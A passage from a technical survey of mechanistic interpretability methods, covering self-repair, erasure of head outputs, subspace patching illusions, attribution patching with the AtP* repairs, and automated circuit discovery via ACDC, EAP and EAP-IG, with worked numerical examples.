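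The mechanism affects which measurement is misleading. In the erasure example, the head's net contribution to the intact model is 0.3, so its direct effect of 1 overstates that contribution. With a backup head, ablation understates the contribution of the removed head, which performed the task in the intact model. Rescaling doesn't involve another component taking over the task, so Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the normalisation factor fixed during ablation and avoiding zero as the replacement value.

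Researchers still disagree about how much compensation is active replacement. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that later components already oppose an earlier component in the intact model, and that ablating it only releases this opposition. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates compensation into weakened suppression, backup and normalisation. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, backup supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of total repair. But this backup term is the net change in all heads and MLP layers other than the removed heads and a set of suppressing heads. It could include weakened opposition from components outside that set, so the result doesn't rule out the explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*.

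The cause is also unclear. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. McGrath and colleagues found the same effect in a model trained without dropout, which shows that dropout isn't necessary. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers each refine the current prediction of the next token, so when one head's contribution is missing, a later head can supply it. In support, they found that the backup name movers began copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But heads with basic functions, such as copying information from the previous token, didn't seem to have backups. Training can also change the amount of self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-2 small on the IOI task increased it for one of the model's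 name movers.

Self-repair at these levels may be less of a problem for circuit searches than it appears. Rushing and Nanda point out that finding a circuit only requires deciding whether each component matters, and a few components matter far more than the rest. An important head with 70% repair can still stand out. This argument is weaker for components near the cut-off, and it fails where repair is nearly complete, as it was for the name movers as a group.

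### When later heads erase an earlier head's output

Direct logit attribution assumes that whatever a component writes stays in the residual stream until the end. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a head in a four-layer language model for which this is false. They measured how much of each component's output remained at later points in the stream. The share that remains is a · b / |b|², where b is the component's output and a is the stream at the later point. It is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if nothing is left in b's direction.

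The share of one layer 0 head's output remaining in the residual stream stayed near 1 until layer 2, where the attention heads reduced it to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed about 91% of the first head's output. To test whether this removal depended on the first head's output, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the six heads' value inputs. The share then stayed at 0.91.

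On ordinary text, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution to the difference between the model's top two predictions. Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts for which direct logit attribution gave the head a large role. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its apparent support for "bottom" hardly changed, so the head wasn't using the prompt to choose that word. The same replacement removed most of the apparent support from other high-scoring heads.

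That last test isn't enough to show erasure, because head C in the three-head model also gives the same support to "Mary" on every prompt, and its contribution is real. The measurements of the residual stream provide the evidence that later heads cancel the output. Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model, but the MLP layers that McGrath and colleagues observed in a much larger model cause the same problem. Janiak and colleagues recommend using prompts with different right answers, so that a constant contribution averages out, and checking direct logit attribution against activation patching.

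### How patching a direction can create a pathway

Patching a whole component is often too coarse, because one activation can carry several pieces of information. Many researchers think that a model represents each piece as a direction in the space of activations. To patch along a direction v, a vector of length 1, they change only the part of the activation that lies along v:

patched activation = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

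where h is the activation in the current run and h′ is the activation from the other prompt. A method called distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a v for which the patch has the desired effect on the output.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can work even if the model never used v. Their example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃. The first value varies with the input but can't affect the output, so they call it disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. Only the third carries the signal. Now take an input of 1 and patch from an input of 5, along the direction halfway between the first two values, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

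1. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for the current input and (5, 0, 5) for the other one.
2. Their projections on v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, which differ by 4/√2.
3. Adding 4/√2 times v means adding (2, 2, 0), so the patched values are (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the patch had replaced the signal.

The patch took the difference between the inputs from the disconnected value and added half of it to the dormant value. Replacing the first two values completely would give (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, so the pair has no effect on the output.

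Makelov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 small. In the IOI task, the S-inhibition heads write whether the repeated name came first or second to the residual stream, where the name movers read it. The layer 8 MLP lies between the two groups of heads, but earlier work had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in this MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream just after it, and tested both directions on new names and sentences. The table gives the average reduction in the logit difference. At 100% the two names have equal logits, and above that the wrong name has the higher logit.

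| What they patched | Neurons of MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of the neurons' activity is easy to identify because a matrix converts 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers for the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. For the residual stream, they removed the part that the name movers' queries can't read. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in every test, while the MLP direction depended on activity that can't normally reach the output. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, which is strong evidence that such a direction need not reflect anything the layer has learned.

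For factual recall, they trained directions in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL to change one answer into another, such as "Paris" into "Rome" for the location of the Eiffel Tower. Patching along these directions often worked, but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. They also showed that ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 closely resemble interventions along one direction, and that these interventions also needed the disconnected part to work. This could explain the result of Hase and colleagues described in the previous section, because an edit can succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

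### Whether the effect is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions are common but reject the word "illusion". They regard the directions as facts about how networks distribute information. They also argue that the test can reject a genuine direction. In the copying network, the third hidden value carries the signal, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a patch along this direction raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5.

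This objection depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the remaining vector shorter than 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as the definition of a patch requires, the output is 5 again. But the same is true of the illusory direction, so the rescaled test can't distinguish the two here. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps more of its effect, 40% compared with 20%. The copying network shows how a misleading patch can arise, but it is too simple to show whether the test detects one. Makelov and colleagues note that which direction counts as genuine in this network depends on the choice of coordinates. They argue that in a real transformer, making the illusory direction look natural would mean mixing the activations of different components.

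In the IOI result, the MLP patch made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find anything, and note that the logit difference can halve without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to the same signal, so a component that consistently removes nearly half of the logit difference matters even if it can't reverse the answer alone. The two groups agree on the signal's location. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they also found the name-position signal in the residual stream and hardly any of it in the MLP layer. Someone who relied on the logit difference could have accepted the MLP direction, which they would have rejected from the start if they had required the answer to change.

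Their criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction that turns "Paris" into "Rome" for one pair may do nothing for any other, so its success is weak evidence of how the model recalls facts. The experiment is therefore also weaker evidence of how often a properly trained search goes wrong. The criticism doesn't affect the IOI result, which used separate test data.

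The MLP layer may contain two real signals that cancel out, or it may contain no relevant signal until the patch creates one. Patching the whole layer has almost no effect in either case, so it can't distinguish between them. Makelov and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely, because their argument implies that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components contains a direction that changes the model's output when patched. They recommend searching for a direction in the residual stream, where all earlier components' outputs combine, and then checking which components write to it and which read from it.

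Work from 2025 focused less on the word "illusion" and more on when these pathways matter. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, hidden pathways like those in the previous section can be harmless for some purposes but can also undermine claims about how the model works naturally. It is still unknown how often learned directions rely on these pathways in practice. Liu and Chen's test for neurons outside their usual range would flag the copying network, where the dormant value jumps from 0 to 2, but it could easily miss a direction spread over thousands of neurons that each move only slightly.

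## Attribution patching, the components it misses and the AtP* repair, 2022–2024

Activation patching would take 2.7 billion runs to score every component in the Chinchilla example from the first section, and 270 billion to average the scores over 100 prompt pairs. Attribution patching (AtP) estimates all the scores with about as much compute as four runs per prompt pair, but it gives some important components very low scores. Kramár and colleagues identified two common reasons for this and proposed a corrected method, AtP\*.

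### Replacing a rerun with a slope

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes the method, which came from a project at the AI company Anthropic in early 2022. Other researchers had already used similar formulas to decide which parts of a network to delete.

Let a be a component's activation on the clean prompt and a′ its activation on the corrupted prompt. Let f(x) be the metric when the model runs on the clean prompt with the component set to x. Activation patching measures

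I(n) = f(a′) − f(a)

If f is smooth, a Taylor expansion around a gives

f(a′) = f(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇f(a) + terms in the square and higher powers of (a′ − a)

where ∇f(a) is the gradient of the metric at the clean activation. AtP keeps the first-order term and drops the rest:

estimate of I(n) = (a′ − a) · ∇f(a)

This replaces the curve f with its tangent at the clean value. The whole procedure has four steps:

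1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every a′.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store every a.
3. Run one backward pass from the metric and store every gradient.
4. For each component, multiply the change in activation by the gradient.

A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, and the last step is negligible, so the total is about four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so a 100-token prompt has 120,000 combinations of head and position to patch. Nanda estimates that patching them one by one would take about 30,000 times as much compute as AtP. He acknowledges that the comparison is a little unfair, because an experimenter could first patch each head at all positions together, then patch individual positions only for the heads that matter.

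In the three-head model from the first section, head A's output, a, goes from 1 on the clean prompt to 0 on the corrupted one. Suppose head B adds 6a − 3 to the logit difference. The slope is then 6, and AtP's estimate for A is −1 × 6 = −6, which matches the exact effect. If B's contribution instead jumps from −3 to 3 when a passes 0.5, a tiny change to a has no effect. The slope is then 0, so AtP gives A a score of 0, although the exact effect is still −6.

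Unlike exact effects, AtP scores also add up. An attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score for the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. Scores for heads in different layers can't be added this way, because the later head's output depends on the earlier one's. With several prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates, so a component that helps on some prompts and hurts on others still gets a high score.

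### Nanda's comparison with activation patching

Nanda compared attribution patching with activation patching on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using denoising. The two methods agreed well for the outputs of most layers and for attention heads' outputs, queries, keys, values and attention weights, which was enough to recover the broad outline of the IOI circuit. They agreed poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. Nanda thinks this MLP layer acts as an extension of the token embeddings. Tokens are discrete, so there's little reason to expect the layer's output to change linearly as one token's representation moves towards another's.

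The poor result for the residual stream was surprising because almost no computation remains after the last layers. Nanda attributes it to layer normalisation. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, (1, 0) on the clean prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupted one. Both have length 1, so dividing by the length changes neither. But the gradient of this division leaves out any change along the stream's current direction. At (1, 0), it includes the gain in the second number but not the loss of the first, so AtP estimates (1, 1) instead of (0, 1). If later components read only the first number, AtP gives a score of 0 to a patch that removed everything they use.

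Nanda suggested treating the normalisation factor as a constant, which gives the right answer in this example. Kramár and colleagues found geometrically that this can also make the estimate worse. If the stream grows from (1, 0) to (1.2, 0), normalisation cancels the growth. The ordinary gradient correctly gives no change, while a constant factor gives (1.2, 0). They therefore expect a constant factor to help with patches to the whole stream, but not with most patches to single heads or neurons. They did not test this on a trained model.

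Nanda also expected AtP to have trouble with circuits that rely heavily on MLP layers, with early components whose effects pass through many later layers, and with attention weights that start very close to 0 or 1. He expected its estimates to be good near the end of a circuit and for moderate changes, such as an attention weight going from 0.3 to 0.7. AtP also misses behaviour that requires two components to change together, although patching one component at a time misses this too.

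The error might even help AtP find the backup heads described in the previous section. A backup head's responses may mostly cancel over the full change from one prompt to the other, so activation patching shows little effect. But the slope at the starting point can still be steep, and AtP then gives the head a high score.

Nanda presented these predictions as speculation, and his evidence came from one task in one small model. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports less encouraging results for edges. Their estimated and exact effects correlated only weakly (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were typically about twice the exact effects.

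AtP can still be useful with errors of this size if researchers use it as a filter and measure only the highest-scoring components with activation patching. Kramár and colleagues concentrated on false negatives, important components with low scores, because the filter may leave them unmeasured. A false positive, an unimportant component with a high score, adds just one unnecessary run.

### Saturated attention

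When a patch changes only one key, the attention weight on its position follows a sigmoid curve:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where s measures how far the position's matching score exceeds the combined score of the other positions. The curve is steep around s = 0 and almost flat at both ends, where the weight is close to 0 or 1. Researchers call the flat regions saturated.

Suppose s is 6 on the clean prompt, so the weight is 0.998. The corrupted key lowers s to −2, where the weight is 0.12, so the true change is −0.88. The slope of the curve at s = 6 is only 0.0025. AtP multiplies this slope by the change in s, −8, and estimates a change of −0.02, which is more than 40 times too small.

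The starting point determines the size of the error. For a patch in the other direction, from −2 to 6, the slope at the start is 0.105 and the estimate is 0.84, close to the true change of 0.88. For a patch from 0 to 6, the estimate is 1.5 and the true change is 0.5. This overestimate produces a false positive, which activation patching will reveal. The dangerous patches are those that start on a flat part of the curve and end outside it.

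The same can happen when an attention weight starts near zero. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight α becomes large only after its score has risen by about log(1/α), which is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01.

Kramár and colleagues looked for this failure in Pythia-12B, the largest model they tested, using a prompt about which country a city is in. AtP gave low ranks to many queries and keys with large exact effects, and patching many of these substantially changed an attention weight.

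Their repair recomputes the softmax exactly and uses a gradient only for what comes after it. For a query, they combine the corrupted query with the clean keys, which gives the attention weights that the patch would really produce. The estimate is then

estimate for a query = sum over positions k of (patched weight on k − clean weight on k) × (slope of the metric with respect to the weight on k)

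Suppose the metric in the example rises by 4 for each unit of attention weight on the position and doesn't depend on the weights elsewhere. Plain AtP estimates the change in the metric as −0.02 × 4 = −0.08, while the corrected estimate is −0.88 × 4 = −3.52. The correction computes the change in attention weights exactly, but it still uses a linear approximation for the rest of the model.

Keys take more work because every later position can attend to a key, so changing one key can alter the attention weights of many queries. The estimate for a key adds up the formula above over all of those queries. For a prompt of T tokens, a simple implementation computes T weights for each combination of T keys and T queries, which takes on the order of T³ operations. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to T². When only one score changes, the other weights keep their proportions to one another, so the new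 weight on the patched key determines all the rest. If p is the clean weight on the key and d is the change in its score,

new weight = sigmoid(log(p / (1 − p)) + d)

and every other weight is multiplied by (1 − new weight) / (1 − p). With this shortcut, correcting all queries and keys costs less than two extra forward passes.

### Effects that cancel

A component can affect the output directly and also indirectly, through later layers. When the two effects have opposite signs, a small error in estimating one of them can bring the estimated total close to zero. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the exact total is +0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99, and the estimated total is +0.01, a tenth of the exact value.

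Opposed effects are common in transformers. The previous section described MLP neurons that subtract part of what an earlier head adds, and later heads that erase an earlier head's output. So AtP probably makes this kind of error for at least some components.

The repair, called GradDrop, interrupts the cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer of the model, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. This removes every route that passes through the layer. A model with L layers yields L estimates for each component, which GradDrop combines as

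importance of n = (1 / (L − 1)) × sum over layers of |estimate with that layer dropped|

The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the component's own layer always gives 0.

Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the indirect effect passes through just one of them. Dropping that layer leaves the direct effect, 1.00. Dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten leaves the estimate at 0.01. The sum is 1.10, and dividing by 11 gives 0.10 instead of 0.01. This equals the exact effect only by coincidence, since the same calculation with 36 layers gives 0.04. GradDrop only has to move the component far enough up the ranking for someone to check it, even if the estimated size is wrong.

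GradDrop also has to preserve scores that were already good. Most components affect the output through only a few later layers, and dropping any other layer doesn't change the estimate. If a component in a 12-layer model acts through two later layers, at least 9 of the 11 relevant estimates are unchanged, so its score can't fall below 82% of the plain attribution patching score. GradDrop can create false positives when two effects really cancel. With a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −1.00, the exact total is 0 but GradDrop gives 0.09. This would usually lead to one unnecessary run.

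To check whether cancellation explained the failures they saw, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect, which gives a ratio of 10 in the example above. For the three worst false negatives that GradDrop corrected among Pythia-12B's neurons, the ratios were 12.2, 5.35 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that had any direct effect. The first two fit the explanation well. The third neuron had no direct effect to cancel, so it needs another explanation, perhaps two indirect routes that opposed each other.

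GradDrop needs L backward passes instead of one, or about L/2 if the implementation reuses intermediate results. AtP\* is AtP with both the softmax correction and GradDrop.

Kramár and colleagues also worked out how much computation the repairs would need when applied to edges. They leave GradDrop out of their recommended version because scoring each edge separately already reveals paths that oppose each other. The softmax correction needs more computation than it does for nodes, because each edge into a query or key changes the attention scores differently. On short prompts, it multiplies the computation for scoring these edges by about half the prompt length.

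### The cost of finding every important component

Kramár and colleagues judged a filter by how much compute a researcher would need to find the K components with the largest exact effects, which they call the cost of verified recall. This includes the compute for the estimates and for measuring components one at a time, in order of estimated importance, until all K are found. A perfect ranking that took no compute would need K runs. Correlation between estimated and exact effects would be a poor test of a filter, because thousands of unimportant components would dominate it.

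Suppose ten components matter, and a method ranks nine of them in the top nine but the tenth at 5,000. After the estimates, it takes 9 runs to find the first nine and 5,000 to find all ten. The measure therefore penalises a single bad false negative heavily, while a few false positives near the top hardly affect it.

The tests used four Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. For MLP layers, each neuron at each position was a component. For attention layers, the components were each head's query, key, value and output at each position. The metric was the negative log probability of the right answer. Kramár and colleagues noted that the logit difference might favour AtP because it is linear in the logits. They compared costs on three single prompt pairs and two larger sets:

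| Prompts | Clean version | Corrupted version | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | "City: Barcelona, Country:", answer Spain | "City: Beijing, Country:", answer China | Neurons |
| IOI | Michael and Jessica go to a bar and Michael gives a drink to someone, answer Jessica | Ashley gives the drink instead, answer Michael | Attention |
| Random text | A random passage | An unrelated passage | Both |
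| IOI set (120 pairs) | One of two names occurs twice | Three different names | Attention |
| Article set (100 pairs) | An object that takes "a" | An object that takes "an" | Neurons |

They compared AtP with several ways of using activation patching more cleverly. The simplest measures components in random order. "Blocks" patches fixed groups of components together, then measures the members of the groups with the largest effects. A hierarchical version puts small groups inside larger ones. "Subsampling" patches many random subsets, each containing about 1% or 3% of all components, and estimates a component's effect as

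average effect of subsets that contain n − average effect of subsets that do not

The three grouping methods assume that the effect of patching several components is roughly the sum of their separate effects. They needed fewer runs than measuring every component in random order, but AtP needed far fewer than they did, and AtP\* improved on AtP. AtP and AtP\* were only somewhat less effective on the random passages, where the two prompts have nothing in common and no clear circuit connects them.

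For attention components on the city prompt in Pythia-12B, most of the improvement came from the softmax correction. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the worst false negatives among neurons. It helped less on larger sets of prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair, and averaging over many pairs already reduces it. GradDrop also needs a lot of compute up front for its extra backward passes. These bring no benefit when the plain ranking hasn't missed anything important, and AtP with only the softmax correction then takes less compute.

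The AtP\* paper recommends AtP\* for single prompt pairs. For larger sets of prompts, it recommends AtP with the softmax correction for attention components and plain AtP for neurons. It scores neurons after the nonlinear function, so the estimate doesn't have to approximate that function for the patched neuron. For whole layers, it suggests ordinary activation patching, because there are few layers to measure and the effects of large changes are less likely to be linear.

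The AtP\* paper also measured how much compute it takes to find 90% of the important components instead of all of them. This showed that AtP\*'s remaining false negatives were a small minority. A later result suggests that plain AtP's errors are also concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the test error in GPT-2. Researchers may be able to ignore a few large errors when they want a rough outline of a circuit, but not when they want to show that no other component matters.

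### Limiting the size of what was missed

A researcher who has used activation patching to measure the 1,024 components that AtP\* ranks highest still doesn't know whether a lower-ranked component is important. Measuring all the others would settle this, but AtP\* is meant to avoid that work. Kramár and colleagues instead use subsampling to put a statistical upper limit on the largest effect among the unmeasured components.

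The procedure patches many random subsets of components. For each component outside the top 1,024, it compares the average effect of subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. The difference is an estimate of the component's effect, and the variation between subsets gives its standard error. For a threshold θ, a one-sided statistical test asks whether the data are compatible with an effect at least as large as θ. The test uses

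t = (θ − |difference between the two averages|) / standard error

A large t is evidence that the effect is smaller than θ. The upper limit is the smallest θ for which every remaining component passes the test at the chosen confidence level.

Suppose the difference for one component is 0.02 and its standard error is 0.01. With many samples, 99% confidence requires t to be about 2.33, so θ has to be at least 0.02 + 2.33 × 0.01 = 0.043. Four times as many samples would halve the standard error and lower this minimum to about 0.032. The limit for the whole group is the highest such value among its components.

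In one of the paper's examples, a large false negative remained, and the limit revealed it fairly early. In another, there was none, and the limit kept falling with more samples. The method is especially efficient for large sets of prompts, because each run can use a different subset of components and a different prompt pair. For the set in the paper's example, it took much less compute than measuring 1,024 components on every pair.

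The test assumes that measurements are roughly normally distributed and effects are roughly additive. Kramár and colleagues show that, if components interact in pairs, the estimate for a component is off by p times the sum of its interactions, where p is the probability of including each component in a subset. Smaller subsets reduce this error but include each component less often, so the test requires more runs. The limit applies only to effects that activation patching would detect, so it can't reveal redundant heads like those in the OR gate from the first section.

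### What the tests left open

Kramár and colleagues used activation patching as the ground truth in all their tests, so the tests miss components whose importance is hidden by self-repair. GradDrop may incidentally help a little in finding these components, since one of its backward passes leaves out the layer that compensates. Averaging over many prompts can also hide components. A few mattered only for a particular name in the IOI set, so a search for large average effects would miss them.

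The AtP\* paper evaluated rankings, so its results don't show how accurately AtP\* estimates the size of an effect. It didn't measure how often false positives occur or compare the top components with circuits found by hand. It used few prompts because measuring every exact effect takes a lot of compute, and all its models came from one family.

Another open problem is that AtP\* did noticeably worse on the IOI set when exact effects were measured by denoising. The AtP\* paper has no satisfactory explanation for this. One possible cause is saturation in later heads. AtP\* recomputes the softmax only in the head whose query or key it patches, so if the patch changes the attention of a later head, the estimate still relies on the gradient of that head's softmax.

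Zhang and Wang (2026) make a broader version of this criticism in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They argue that most of AtP's error comes from the response of the later network and that AtP\* corrects only a local part of that error. This is accurate for the softmax correction but less so for GradDrop, which changes how gradients pass through later layers, although it doesn't measure how nonlinear those layers' response is. Later methods try to account for this nonlinearity by averaging gradients at several points between the two activations, as integrated gradients does, or by adding a second-order term.

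Results from other kinds of model are mixed. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared AtP with activation patching on models that control robots from images and written instructions. In one of these models, π0.5, the two methods' results were not significantly correlated (r = 0.089). For one type of change to the instruction, AtP gave its largest positive effect, while activation patching gave a negative one. The comparison used whole layers, where both Nanda and Kramár et al. had warned that AtP might fail, so it is weak evidence about AtP's accuracy on heads or neurons.

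How well AtP\* works on newer models is harder to judge because some later comparisons leave it out. Zhang and Wang omit it from their main comparison because it scores components at a different level of detail. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) studies mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Its AtP baseline includes neither of the AtP\* repairs, GradDrop and the softmax correction for queries and keys. The softmax correction has no direct use when the patch replaces an expert, but GradDrop could still have changed the baseline's results.

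## From scoring components to finding circuits, 2023–2025

Attribution patching gives every component a score, but to find a circuit, researchers also have to choose the connections between components and decide how many to keep. Before 2023 they did this by hand, through many rounds of patching. Researchers judged the first automated methods by how much of a hand-found circuit the methods recovered. Since 2024, they have increasingly compared methods by faithfulness instead.

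### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a workflow shared by earlier circuit studies. Researchers choose a behaviour and a metric, decide how finely to divide the model, and then patch repeatedly to remove whatever the behaviour doesn't need. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates the patching:

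1. Start with every edge of the model in the circuit.
2. Go through the components from the output back to the input.
3. At each component, try removing the incoming edges one by one. To remove an edge, replace the value it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
4. If the circuit's predictions move away from the full model's by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise, put it back.

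The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(model, circuit) = sum over tokens t of P(t) × log(P(t) / Q(t))

where P(t) is the probability that the full model gives to token t, and Q(t) is the circuit's probability. It is zero if the two agree on every token and positive otherwise. ACDC removes an edge if

D(model, circuit without the edge) − D(model, circuit) < τ

ACDC runs each test on what remains of the circuit, so it can handle some redundancy that one-at-a-time scores miss. In the OR gate from the first section, noising either head alone changes nothing, so both heads score zero. ACDC removes the edge of the first head it tests because the other head still produces the behaviour, but it keeps the second head's edge because removing that too would break the behaviour. The resulting circuit works but contains only one of the two heads, and which one depends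 on the order of the tests. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order affected their results.

The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total, so many small losses can add up. It also determines what kind of component the search finds. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.0575 produced a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. None was a negative name mover, a kind of head that lowers the model's score for the right answer. Conmy and colleagues recovered negative name movers when they lowered the threshold to about 0.004, but the circuit then also included many heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported.

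ACDC didn't find the negative heads at any threshold when it used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence. Removing a negative head raises the logit difference, which looks like an improvement, whereas any change in the model's predictions can increase the KL divergence. Searches based on the logit difference could also produce circuits that did the task more strongly than the full model. On IOI, some circuits had a logit difference above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model.

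### Testing ACDC against hand-found circuits

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on five known circuits. Three came from trained language models: IOI, greater-than, and a task in which a small model completes a Python function's documentation. The other two were Tracr programs. For each circuit, the researchers treated the known version as correct and varied ACDC's threshold, recording the share of the circuit's edges that ACDC kept and the share of other edges it kept by mistake. The area under the resulting curve is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for guessing.

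They compared ACDC with two methods adapted from research on making networks smaller. One learns which components to switch off, and the other ranks them by a gradient score, which in their version is the absolute value of the attribution patching estimate. The table shows the areas for ACDC and the gradient ranking with replacement values from corrupted prompts.

| Task | ACDC with KL divergence | ACDC with the task's own metric | Gradient ranking with the task's own metric |
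|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Greater-than | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

ACDC with KL divergence did best on all three, and in one greater-than run it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of them in the hand-found circuit. But the results depended heavily on the metric and on the values given to removed edges. With the task's own metric, ACDC did worse than the gradient ranking on two tasks. It recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly when it replaced the values on removed edges with zeros, but when it used corrupted values, its areas under the curve were only 0.68 and 0.20.

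The reference circuits were also uncertain. The version of the IOI circuit that Conmy and colleagues used has 1,041 edges, partly because they connected whole groups of heads that Wang and colleagues had linked. Conmy and colleagues warn that circuits found by hand probably contain unnecessary edges and leave out important ones.

ACDC runs the model at least once for every edge it tests. A coarse search for the IOI circuit took eight minutes on one A100 GPU, but finer searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

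### Edge attribution patching

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* replaces these repeated runs with a gradient estimate. The method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores the edge from component u to component v as

score(u → v) = (u's output on the corrupted prompt − u's output on the clean prompt) · (gradient of the metric with respect to v's input)

This is the attribution patching formula, except that the gradient for an edge includes only the routes to the output that enter v directly from u, rather than every route from u as it does for a component.

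EAP needs only one backward pass because v's input is the sum of everything that arrives through its edges. A small change has the same effect whichever edge it comes through, so all the edges into v share one gradient. GPT-2 small has 157 sources of output (the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers) and 445 inputs, counting each head's query, key and value separately. The 157 differences and 445 gradients are enough to compute all 32,491 edge scores. EAP then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

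The comparison with ACDC used the three language-model tasks and the same hand-found circuits. EAP had the largest area under the curve on two of the tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did on the third. This was surprising because EAP only approximates the measurement that ACDC makes directly, and the approximation was poor on the Python task, as the previous section described. EAP may have succeeded because a method can recover a circuit without estimating the size of each effect accurately, as long as it ranks the circuit's edges above most others. Errors in the reference circuits also make small differences between methods hard to interpret.

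The largest errors on the Python task all involved edges from the embeddings. As the value on such an edge moved from clean to corrupted, the metric rose steeply at first and then levelled off or fell back, so the slope at the start overestimated the full change. Running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges worked better on this task than EAP alone, and the paper recommends this combination.

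EAP can't use the KL divergence. On the clean prompt, the divergence compares the unmodified model's output with itself, so it is at its minimum of zero. The slope at a minimum is also zero, so every edge gets a score of zero.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

A flat slope at the starting point causes the same failure in saturated attention heads. A method from 2017 for scoring a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image, offers a more general solution. It is called integrated gradients and comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Let x be the input of interest and x′ a baseline, such as a black image. The score of input feature i is

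score(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x

where f is the network's output. If f is smooth, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so they account for the whole difference between the two outputs, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains. A single gradient has no such guarantee.

In the previous section's sigmoid example, patching a key lowered s from 6 to −2. The attention weight changed by −0.88, but the slope at the starting point gave an estimate of only −0.02. Now divide the path into four equal parts and take the slope in the middle of each:

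| s | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the curve | 0.007 | 0.045 | 0.197 | 0.197 |

The average slope is 0.111, and multiplying it by the change in s, −8, gives −0.89. Using four gradients reduces the error from more than 40-fold to about 1%.

Hanna and colleagues combined this idea with EAP. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in m different proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients:

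score(u → v) = (u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · (1/m) × sum for k = 1 to m of the gradient at v's input on blend k

Blend k is k/m times the clean embeddings plus 1 − k/m times the corrupted ones. The blends include the fully clean embeddings but not the fully corrupted ones. Choosing points this way in the sigmoid example would give −0.78, which is less accurate than using midpoints but much better than −0.02. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5, which takes about five times as much compute as EAP. EAP-IG also works with the KL divergence, because the model's predictions on a partly corrupted blend differ from those on the clean prompt, so the gradient is no longer zero.

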